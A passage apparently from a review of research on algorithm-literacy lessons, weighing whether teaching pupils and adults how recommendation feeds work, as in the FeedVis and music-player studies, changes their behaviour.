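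There is no direct evidence that the lessons changed what students did on their phones. Vartiainen and colleagues measured what pupils wrote about Jarmo and how they rated their own knowledge. Some participants in Kondo and colleagues' study wanted to erase their histories or see what platforms had inferred about them, but the researchers didn't check later whether they did anything about it. One 16-year-old thought it would be hard to give companies less data and still keep watching YouTube and Netflix.

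There is some evidence that learning how a feed works affects adults' behaviour. Most of the Facebook users who answered the follow-up email about FeedVis had started trying to influence their feeds, and participants in the music-player experiment rated more songs when they heard that likes counted. But the music listeners did so within minutes, on a player they were using for a study. A pupil has to remember a lesson on collaborative filtering days later, when she is tired and the next video has already started.
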